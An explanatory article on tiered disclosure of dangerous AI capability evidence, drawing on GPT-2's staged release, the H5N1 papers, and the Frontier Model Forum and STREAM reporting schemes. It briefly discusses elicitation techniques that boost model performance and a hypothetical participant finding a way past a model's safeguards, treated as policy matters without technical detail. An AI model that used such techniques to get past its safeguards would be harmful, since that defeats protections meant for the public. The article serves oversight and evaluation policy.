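# Tiered disclosure of hazardous AI capability evidence to decision makers

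## What tiered disclosure is and why hazardous evidence is hard to share

Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of the same evidence, because some people would use parts of it to do harm. In artificial intelligence, it applies to *capability evidence*, which is the test results, transcripts, methods and artefacts that show what an AI system can or cannot do. Companies that build the most capable models test them for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish part of what they find in a *system card*, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Several share many more details with selected outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

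Many people who never see those details still have to act on them. These *decision makers* include officials who might restrict a model, legislators, maintainers of the software it could attack, rival developers about to train a similar model, and the company's own board. A *tier* is a defined audience together with the kinds of evidence it may see. Whoever draws up the tiers has to ask, for each piece of evidence, who needs it and who could abuse it.

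### The parts of an evaluation

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its new model 200 questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments. The model answers 64% correctly, while specialists with doctorates average 50%. Besides these scores, the developer now has a description of the method, a few example questions, the full set with its answer key, and transcripts of everything the model wrote. It also has notes on *elicitation*, the techniques its engineers used to get the model's best performance, and a list of known weaknesses.

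| Part | Who needs it, and for what | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Legislators, boards and the public, to know whether there is a problem | A hint that this model is worth trying |
| Method | Officials and rival developers, to judge the result and run similar tests | Little from an outline; a fully worked-out threat scenario is close to a plan |
| Example tasks | Any lay reader, to see how hard the test is | Little, once someone has blacked out the organism and the technique |
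| Full task set | Outside reviewers, to rerun the test | A list of the obstacles experts think matter, with solutions |
| Transcripts | Reviewers and government specialists, to see whether the answers would work | The help itself |
| Elicitation techniques | Reviewers and rival developers, to judge whether the model could do better still | Instructions for getting the same performance |
| Known weaknesses | Every reader, for flaws in the test; the engineers responsible, for flaws in the safeguards | A way past the safeguards |

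A legislator deciding whether to write a law can manage with the top three rows, but the rows that would settle whether the headline is true are mostly the hazardous ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), explains why. The same model can score very differently depending on how testers elicit its capabilities, and earlier work cited in the paper found that tools, supporting software or step-by-step reasoning could each lift a model to the level of much larger ones. A low score therefore means little until the reader knows how hard the testers tried. The reader also needs to know which safeguards were running, because a model that refuses dangerous questions looks incapable until somebody finds a way around the refusals.

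They propose partly redacting example tasks. In one example, they hide the pathogen, the gene and roughly a thousand words of the answer, but leave the question's structure visible and state that its difficulty is at the 54th percentile for the test. Where even that would reveal too much, they want the developer to give the details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the parts of biology tests into public, trusted-network and private tiers.

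### Information hazards and attention hazards

The vocabulary for the right-hand column comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information because its harms are mostly obvious.

Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A *data hazard* is specific information that can cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can cause harm even without the details, because a competent person can work them out. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will do it. An *attention hazard* arises from drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one already published.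 Someone who wants to cause harm must search among countless options, and experts who publicly focus their worry on one option shorten the search.

In the invented evaluation, the transcripts are a data hazard. Redaction, removing passages before a wider audience sees a document, deals with that hazard but does much less to avoid drawing attention to the dangerous material. Readers still learn that the evaluation was about viruses, and the black bars show them where the valuable information is. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

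His paper catalogues harms and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. So calling a finding an information hazard gives a reason for caution but doesn't settle whether withholding it is right.

### Four families of practice

Software engineers, governments and biologists faced this problem well before AI developers did. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maintainer privately, then publishes the finding once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The agreed period of silence is called the *embargo*. After publication, outsiders can check whether the flaw was real.

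Classified briefing suits evidence that may never be made public. People with a security clearance see the evidence, and everyone else sees at most the decision that follows. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that some participants in a workshop of 22 experts wanted AI risk information to be shared in a similar way, with the level of detail set by clearance or legal mandate.

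Biologists use the term *dual-use research of concern* for legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. Reviewers at a funder, university or journal weigh the benefits of such a study against its dangers, and may ask for changes to the experiment or the paper.

The redacted laboratory report is the newest of the four. An AI developer removes passages from a system card, or from a *risk report* that argues how much danger its models pose and why, before publishing it. The developer gives a fuller version to an *outside reviewer*. This is a person or body independent of the company who reports a judgement to everyone else. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) records that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, committed to such an arrangement in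 April 2026.

### GPT-2 and the suspicion of hype

The best-known early attempt at tiered disclosure in AI involved GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The company called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released a technical paper, some samples and a small version of the model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

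In May OpenAI turned this into a plan it called staged release. It published a model about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size model in August, and the full model in November. By August, it had also arranged for selected partners to study the unreleased version, including Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

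Many machine-learning researchers saw withholding the model as a deliberate effort to create hype, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and many complained that the decision made the work harder to replicate and verify. People in AI policy mostly approved. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that a few journalists had access to the full model before the research came out, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. The tiers thus gave those journalists more access than most of the scientists who could have tested the claim. The samples OpenAI showed were also weak evidence, because it had picked them by hand, as it admitted in a footnote.

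To check for themselves, outsiders could run the small GPT-2 model and, with enough skill and money, build the large one. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 by August. One independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

The partners' results informed the final decision. In Cornell's survey, text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the half-size model already in circulation, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that nine months of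 caution helped prevent misuse.

The suspicion that such warnings are hype has persisted since GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the critic Gary Marcus noted that some of the same people were behind both announcements and described the pattern as "scare, hype, release". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity. This is a fair point about incentives, but it does not show that the warning was false, since a company can also profit from a correct warning.

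### What a developer's word is worth

A developer with a product to sell also has the opposite temptation, to make its model look safer than it is. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A company can mislead without fraud on that scale, by testing its model only with the safeguards switched on or by reporting a score without saying how it got it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe added that, without some protection from liability, anyone who finds a danger has strong reasons not to disclose it before there is a fix.

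Readers cannot tell from a redacted report whether its claims are exaggerated or understated. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce.

Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. Developers call about 90% of the safe models safe, but they also call about 60% of the dangerous ones safe because they want to ship. They therefore vouch for 72 safe models and 12 dangerous ones. A reader who hears a developer call a model safe should put the chance that it is dangerous at 12 in 84, or about 14%, which is six points lower than the initial 20%.

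Suppose an outside reviewer judges the same 100 models. The reviewer also calls 90% of the safe models safe, but calls only 10% of the dangerous ones safe. The reviewer therefore approves 72 safe models and 2 dangerous ones, so a little under 3% of the approved models are dangerous.

The developer and the reviewer are equally likely to call a safe model "safe", but they differ in how often they say the same of a dangerous one. The developer is 1.5 times as likely to say "safe" of a safe model as of a dangerous one, and the reviewer is 9 times as likely. If the ratio were 1, the reader's estimate would stay at 20%, however confident the announcement. A statement is informative only if the speaker would have said something different had it been false. This applies to alarms too. If a company would announce a frightening model every spring whatever its tests found, its announcements give no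 information about the danger.

These percentages are made up, and in real cases the reader has to guess the 60 and the 10 from what the speaker stood to gain and what the reviewer was able to see. A reviewer who sees only transcripts that the developer selected will tend to be wrong whenever the developer is, so the reviewer's confirmation adds almost nothing to the developer's claim. Small increases in access can matter a good deal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of the system prompt, the standing instructions a company attaches to its model. An evaluator who can see the system prompt may be able to tell whether the model failed a dangerous question because it was unable to answer or because the instructions forbade an answer.

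Control over publication matters as much. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) list four things the public might get from a review: nothing, confirmation that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They favour the detailed report, with a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive passages. The reviewer would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a redaction removes hazardous details or embarrassing findings.

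When even a confidential review is impossible, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let the developer mention the finding as background but not use it to support a claim such as "below the danger threshold". Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, worries that a general exception for hazardous information could become a cover for selective secrecy. He proposes a public log of what kinds of material are withheld, who signed the decision and when they will review it. A developer can also publish a *hash commitment*, a short code that doesn't reveal a secret document but can later be used to check that it hasn't changed. Independent checking of any sort still seems rare. In Navaie's small pilot count of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim.

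Three questions bring out how a given arrangement worked.

1. Who saw what, and when? A briefing that arrives after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it.
2. Why should anyone have believed it? The answer depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.
3. What could a person who had no access to the evidence check? With GPT-2 that person could run a smaller model, or build a copy.

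## The 2011–2012 H5N1 papers and review of dual-use research

In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread that way.

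The experiments suggested that H5N1 might become able to spread through the air between mammals. Health officials needed to know that, but the methods could also help someone make such a virus on purpose. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature* when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. The board had no legal power to stop or change a paper.

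### Two reviews and two answers

Fouchier had already described his result in general terms in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press covered the result heavily, so anyone who followed the news knew that the experiment had worked, whatever the board decided about the methods.

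On 30 November the board verbally asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish* (2011). NIH announced the advice on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board wanted both journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let a reader repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had never asked for this before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

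The editors agreed to consider withholding the full details if there was a way to give them to the flu researchers and surveillance teams who needed them, a condition later described in NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The US government began looking for a way to do this. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they eventually extended to a year.

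In February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened experts in Geneva, where the authors presented unpublished data. Afterwards 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. The authors revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Its members read the new manuscripts, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts, journal editors and foreign health officials. National security officials gave them a classified briefing. They then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

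Until then, people outside the review could check almost nothing. In December, the board could hardly explain why the details were dangerous without revealing them. Its March report, *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012), was more informative because it recorded the votes and printed the minority's reasons. It showed that a third of the voting members, who had read everything, still thought Fouchier's results were too dangerous to communicate.

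### The case for redaction and the case for publication

The board originally argued that the public benefited mainly from the warning, which the journals could publish without the full details. The board acknowledged "clear benefits" from the research, according to Asia Research News' *Comment*, but feared that full details would help a person, organisation or government develop similar viruses for harmful purposes. Red Deer Advocate's *High risk take down* reported that Robert Webster, a prominent flu researcher who was not on the board, expected the details to leak anyway but still opposed publishing them. His position is consistent, since a leak that takes a year and reaches fewer people does less harm than a journal article.

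By March the majority favored publication for three main reasons. They now judged that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They thought knowing the mutations could help health workers spot dangerous strains in animals and people. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful for public health, and so would cooperate less on flu.

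The minority disputed the first two. They read Fouchier's manuscript as describing viruses that spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original strain. On surveillance, they pointed out that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance was in any case too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

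I think the surveillance argument favours the minority in the short run, because a list of mutations is of little use to a surveillance system that cannot look for them in time. But the vote depended largely on whether the paper was a usable recipe, and members reading the same text disagreed about that. The board later wrote that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

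The vote is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and no agency would do it. These are reasons to prefer publication to a redaction that keeps the details from health workers, but they don't make the methods less useful to an attacker.

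### Why nobody built the middle tier

The journals' condition called for tiered access, in which everyone could read the conclusions but only selected flu specialists could read the methods. In March officials told the board that they had not yet found a mechanism for this. In November the board reported that the choice was still "binary": researchers could publish openly, or the government could severely restrict the information, for example by classifying it.

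One obstacle was deciding who qualified to receive the text. The government spoke of people with "appropriate credentials and affiliations", and the board spoke of a legitimate need to know. Neither phrase makes clear whether a veterinary laboratory in a country with infected poultry should get the text, or who would vouch for its staff. Including more people makes the tier more useful for surveillance but makes the text harder to keep secret. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200.

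Someone also had to hold the text, check applicants and take responsibility for mistakes. A US agency would have been an awkward choice because the research concerned every country with H5N1, and Berns's account suggests that no international body wanted the role.

Tiered disclosure also raised legal problems. The board mentioned "complex questions", many of them legal, but didn't list them. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency needs a legal exemption to refuse. Classification would have provided one, but it would also have shut out most of the foreign health workers the tier was meant for. Export controls apply when sensitive technical information crosses a border, even if the recipient is a hospital. Publishing everything removed the need to choose recipients, but Fouchier still had to deal with export law.

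A workable middle tier in biology did come later, when Microsoft researchers arranged controlled access to the sensitive parts of a protein-design study.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a possible export of weapons-related technology. In March 2012 the health minister said that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The European permit rules covered applied but not fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work was fundamental. He feared that applying would set a precedent. He called the demand censorship and considered submitting the paper without permission, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export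 research* (2012).

The penalties were up to six years in prison and about $102,000 in fines. Fouchier applied for a licence on 24 April and had it by 27 April.

Fouchier's employer then sued to overturn the principle that scientists need a licence to publish. A district court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. On 15 July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so there was nothing left to decide. The appeal therefore left open whether publishing a method in a journal counts as exporting it. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts the case.

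The Dutch government, unlike the American board, thus had the power to block the paper. It could have done so even after the board had approved it, although the United States had funded the work and an American journal was going to print it.

### How dual-use review works

The H5N1 papers reached the board as finished manuscripts, although dual-use review is supposed to begin much earlier, when the research is proposed. The details of the procedure have changed over the years, but it broadly runs as follows.

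1. The researchers check whether the project is in scope. Under the US policy of March 2012, it was in scope if it involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and they could reasonably expect it to produce any of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. H5N1 was on the list.
2. A committee at the university or institute examines the project. Under the 2026 rules, the committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The institution may ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements.
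3. The researchers and the committee weigh risks against benefits. The board's own checklist covers how someone could misuse the information, how soon, and whether the public might misunderstand it. It also covers who could use the information for good, and how soon. If misuse could cause severe harm soon, with readily available materials, little skill and no adequate countermeasure, the board's advice is not to communicate the research at all.
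4. They write a plan for reducing the risks and communicating the results. They can change the experiment or tighten security at the laboratory. In the publication they can remove passages, delay the paper until a countermeasure exists, or limit who receives it.
5. The funder decides. It can refuse to pay for good science if the risks remain too high. From 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a review above the funding agency for certain H5N1 experiments. A negative decision blocked the grant, while a positive one left the agency free to fund it or not.

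### US policy from 2012 to late 2026

The H5N1 case showed that the US had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic pathogen. The government wrote and revised one over the next fourteen years.

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Funding agencies screen for the 15 agents and seven effects |
| February 2013 | HHS framework for H5N1 | Certain experiments need review above the funding agency and must meet seven criteria |
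| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | Universities and institutes oversee their own projects |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops funding certain flu, SARS and MERS experiments |
| January and December 2017 | White House guidance, then an HHS framework | Review depends on the pathogen a project might create; HHS ends its pause |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One policy covers dual-use research and pandemic pathogens |
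| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The president orders a suspension of some research and a new policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans funding for seven kinds of experiment and plans a single review body |

The 2013 framework required that researchers expect to share their results broadly, while the 2017 guidance required only that they expect to communicate them "responsibly", which left room for withholding details. Both had what Epstein calls a "No Blue Sky" principle, which in the 2017 version allowed researchers to create a dangerous pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic. Research on any other such pathogen would guard against a threat that only the research was likely to create. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping this principle.

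The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises US legislators, noted that the May 2025 order left it unclear whether the older policies would still govern the research until the White House replaced the 2024 policy. The order's 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025, but the replacement is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July.

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could both produce at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and seriously harm society. The definition of such harm explicitly includes an information hazard. One of the seven outcomes is recreating an extinct agent, the kind of work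 the board had wanted published openly in 2005. If a project might have one of these outcomes, a single independent body must advise the funder on whether the ban applies.

Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves foreign entities that the government has listed as a concern. The policy also does little to create the missing middle tier, a way of sharing withheld methods with selected readers. Researchers may have to alert journals before they submit a paper, and editors "could consider" stricter review, but no one has to set up such a system.

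The policy was not yet fully in operation in early December 2026, and no agency appeared to have published its guidance. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Research that NIH had already paused stays paused, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The pause covers 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

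In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The suspension of tuberculosis projects lends some support to the worry that the policy is too broad, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

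### Late review and dependence on researchers

By the time the board saw the H5N1 papers, both groups had made their viruses and Fouchier had described his at a conference. The board could still influence who read the methods, but it was too late to ask whether a safer experiment would have answered the same question. The board acknowledged this in March 2012, when it urged the government to identify such problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript was ready. AI developers face a similar difficulty if they first test for a dangerous ability after training a model, because withholding the results does not remove the ability.

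Epstein thinks the 2012 policy would have caught both experiments at the proposal stage. Some researchers object that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce, or there would be no need to do it. Epstein replies that a policy meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on reasonable predictions. That seems right, but predictions will sometimes be wrong. The 2026 rules therefore require researchers to keep assessing their work, to stop at once if it may have crossed into the prohibited category, and to notify the funder within 24 hours. The rules still leave out much privately funded research. Institutions that take federal money for life-science research must report such projects, but the policy only encourages other institutions to follow similar procedures.

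Even an early review depends heavily on what researchers tell the reviewers. Between the board's two votes, one of the researchers clarified that the altered virus spread through the air but was lethal only when ferrets were inoculated directly. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought a better understanding of the work's public-health implications had influenced the board. The researchers wanted to publish, so they had an incentive to offer reassuring information. The board could check that information against the data, the classified briefing and the views of other flu experts, but its members could not repeat the experiment themselves.

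Reviewers also cannot assess a project that nobody refers for review. HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years under its 2017 framework. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions conducted research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the narrow definition. If they understood it, most of the relevant research was escaping review.

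Senior government officials also disagreed about the definition. NIH had funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology after deciding that the 2014 pause did not apply. It required the laboratory to stop and report back if an altered virus grew much better than the original, so the safeguard relied on the laboratory's own measurements. NIH has said that this project could not have produced the virus behind COVID-19. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research there, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious-disease institute, denied it. Epstein attributes the dispute to the term, which Paul used for any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci used for work that required the special review.

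The 2026 policy is meant to make researchers' statements more reliable. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal is in scope, and an official at their institution must certify that the application is truthful. Researchers who make a false declaration can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Each year, the new review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is out of scope. Funding agencies must also look for projects that researchers failed to flag.

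The public will see less. The review body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security or reveal confidential business information. The policy does not require anyone to publish the declarations or the audit results.

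## Sorting biology evaluations into three tiers, and Microsoft's protein-design study

The H5N1 reviewers had to choose an audience for finished papers one at a time and under pressure. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, proposed general recommendations that a developer could apply to any biology test. The recommendations came out of discussions among experts and reflected "preliminary thinking" across the member firms. They advise developers to share information more widely only when highly confident that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

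### The Forum's three tiers

| Tier | What normally belongs there | What belongs there unless the results change the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of any human participants; limitations | Names of the models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Fully specified threat scenarios; detailed analysis and interpretation; techniques for enhancing the model |
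| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

The trusted networks can include government agencies, researchers, rival developers, important suppliers and third parties who pass information between them. The private tier is for those responsible for addressing the danger, such as the developer's staff and sometimes a government agency. Information about a weakness can be shared beyond the private tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months, as with a software flaw under embargo.

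The public tier includes the model's score, the score of any human comparison group, and the overall level of risk with and without safeguards. The public should also get at least one example question from each benchmark, with any hazardous details blacked out.

The Forum sorts by commercial sensitivity as well as danger. It keeps some test methods out of public view because they are proprietary, and gives commercial concerns as one of its reasons for keeping training data private. So someone who learns that an item is restricted to trusted networks can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its own business.

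### When the tier depends on the result

Developers may move eight of the items in the table, including the model's name, to a different tier after seeing the results. A report should normally name the model, but if the test shows that one model is unusually good at producing harmful information and poorly protected, naming it would direct attackers to it. The Frontier Model Forum gives conflicting advice about a dangerous model that is already on sale. In one passage it favours naming the model so that outside security experts can help fix it, but in another it advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could seriously increase biological risks.

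Some experts told the Forum that developers should publish more detail of every kind when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the model turns out to have the ability, the developer could publish little more than the level of risk. One argument for this difference is that a developer may use a claim of inability to justify releasing a model, so outsiders need to be able to check that claim. Publication should also do less harm when the model lacks the ability, because transcripts of useless answers to questions about pathogens won't help an attacker.

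The point about harm applies to transcripts but not to the test itself, because a set of expert questions with correct answers is just as hazardous when the model scores 5% as when it scores 95%. The point also assumes that the model really is incapable. If the engineers failed to get the model's best performance, a full account of what they tried would show attackers which approaches to skip. But it would also show other researchers what the engineers had overlooked, and without it the mistake might go uncorrected until somebody exploited it.

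If developers publish details about weak models and withhold them for dangerous ones, withholding details suggests that a model is dangerous. Of the 100 imaginary models from earlier, 20 were dangerous. If developers publish full reports on 90% of the safe models but only 5% of the dangerous ones, 8 safe models and 19 dangerous ones get thin reports. A reader who sees a thin report should therefore put the chance that the model is dangerous at 19 in 27, or about 70%.

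That does little damage if the developer has already published the level of risk. It matters more when an omission reveals something specific. The Forum allows developers to leave out the sub-domain, such as virology, if the results make it sensitive. If a company named the sub-domain in its last four reports and wrote only "biology" in the fifth, attentive readers could suspect that the new results were sensitive.

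If developers also published thin reports on half of the safe models, out of haste or to protect trade secrets, 40 safe models would have thin reports alongside the 19 dangerous ones. The chance that a model with a thin report is dangerous would then fall to 32%. Better reporting habits would therefore make each remaining omission stronger evidence of danger.

A developer can avoid sending the signal by deciding what to publish before it sees the results. This has little downside for items such as the sub-domain. With transcripts, the developer would have to either publish dangerous ones or withhold harmless ones that outsiders could use to check its claims, so some leakage is probably worth accepting.

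### The disagreement over elicitation

The experts could not agree on which tier elicitation techniques, which the Forum calls model enhancements, belonged in. Many wanted developers to publish them so that readers could interpret low scores. Others worried that this would show malicious users how to get more out of a model. Without a consensus, the Forum put the techniques in the trusted tier.

It also suggested a compromise, in which the developer publishes the number of hours its engineers spent or a general principle such as letting the model use tools. Hours are a weak substitute, because two teams can each report 200 hours when only one of them used a method that works. Still, if a developer reports only three hours, readers have good reason to distrust a low score.

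### An invented uplift study

A *human uplift study* measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with only ordinary tools such as internet search. Suppose a developer recruits 60 biology graduates who have never used a certain laboratory technique. It randomly assigns half of them to use the internet alone and the other half to use its new model as well. Each person writes a plan for a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one, and experts grade the plans without knowing who had the model. Nine of the 30 people without the model pass, compared with 18 of the 30 with it.

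Engineers spent 150 hours improving the model's performance before the study. During the study, one participant accidentally found a way around the safeguards. Under the Forum's scheme, three decision makers might receive the following.

| Item | Legislator | Rival developer | Biosecurity agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and design | Randomised trial of whether the model helps novices plan laboratory work | Full protocol and grading rules, unless the developer keeps them private | Full protocol and grading rules |
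| Participants | 60 biology graduates new to the technique | Same | Same |
| Example task | One task with sensitive details blacked out | The complete task | The complete task |
| Results | 9 of 30 against 18 of 30, with an overall level of risk | Which steps the model helped with | Which steps, and what that implies for an attack |
| Threat scenario | A general description | Full scenario, unless the possible harm is very great | Full scenario |
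| Elicitation | Perhaps "150 hours, using a search tool" | The techniques | The techniques |
| Way around the safeguards | Nothing until the developer fixes it | At most, that some model has such a weakness | The exact method, if the agency needs it |
| Training data | Perhaps that the developer left out virology papers | Same | Details, if the agency needs them |
| Full set of tasks | Nothing | Possibly, by special arrangement | The set, if the agency needs it |

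The legislator can check how precise the result is without seeing anything hazardous. With 30 people in each group, the difference of 30 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 54 points, so the model probably helped, but perhaps only slightly. The legislator can't judge whether the harmless procedure is a good stand-in for the dangerous one, and no one outside the trusted tier can tell whether the 150 hours brought out the model's full ability.

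The rival developer could use the elicitation techniques to test its own model before release. But those techniques may also improve commercial products, so the company that discovered them has a reason to keep them secret, and the scheme doesn't require it to share them. The rule about weaknesses is also hard to apply here, because the Forum would let the trusted tier know that a weakness exists only if nobody reveals which model has it, and that is impossible in a study of one named model.

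The agency gets the most information, but only where it is relevant to a decision the agency has to make. The Forum doesn't specify who judges relevance, so in practice the developer would. The agency would struggle to argue that it needs details of a weakness it has never heard of.

### What STREAM adds

Members of the Forum's trusted networks don't have to report to the public. A government specialist could read the full protocol, conclude that the study was badly designed, and never tell the legislator. STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, partly addresses this. It requires developers to report what a reader needs to judge a test, and to explain any omission of hazardous details.

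The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Some of what the evaluator should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The type of attacker and the ability that the test measures; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions; who or what graded the answers; how far graders agreed |
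| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; techniques used |
| Model's performance | Average or best score; statistical uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human participants performed and who they were, or why there was no human comparison |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion; what would prove it wrong; expected performance of models in the near future; time allowed for reviewing results before release; notable disagreements |

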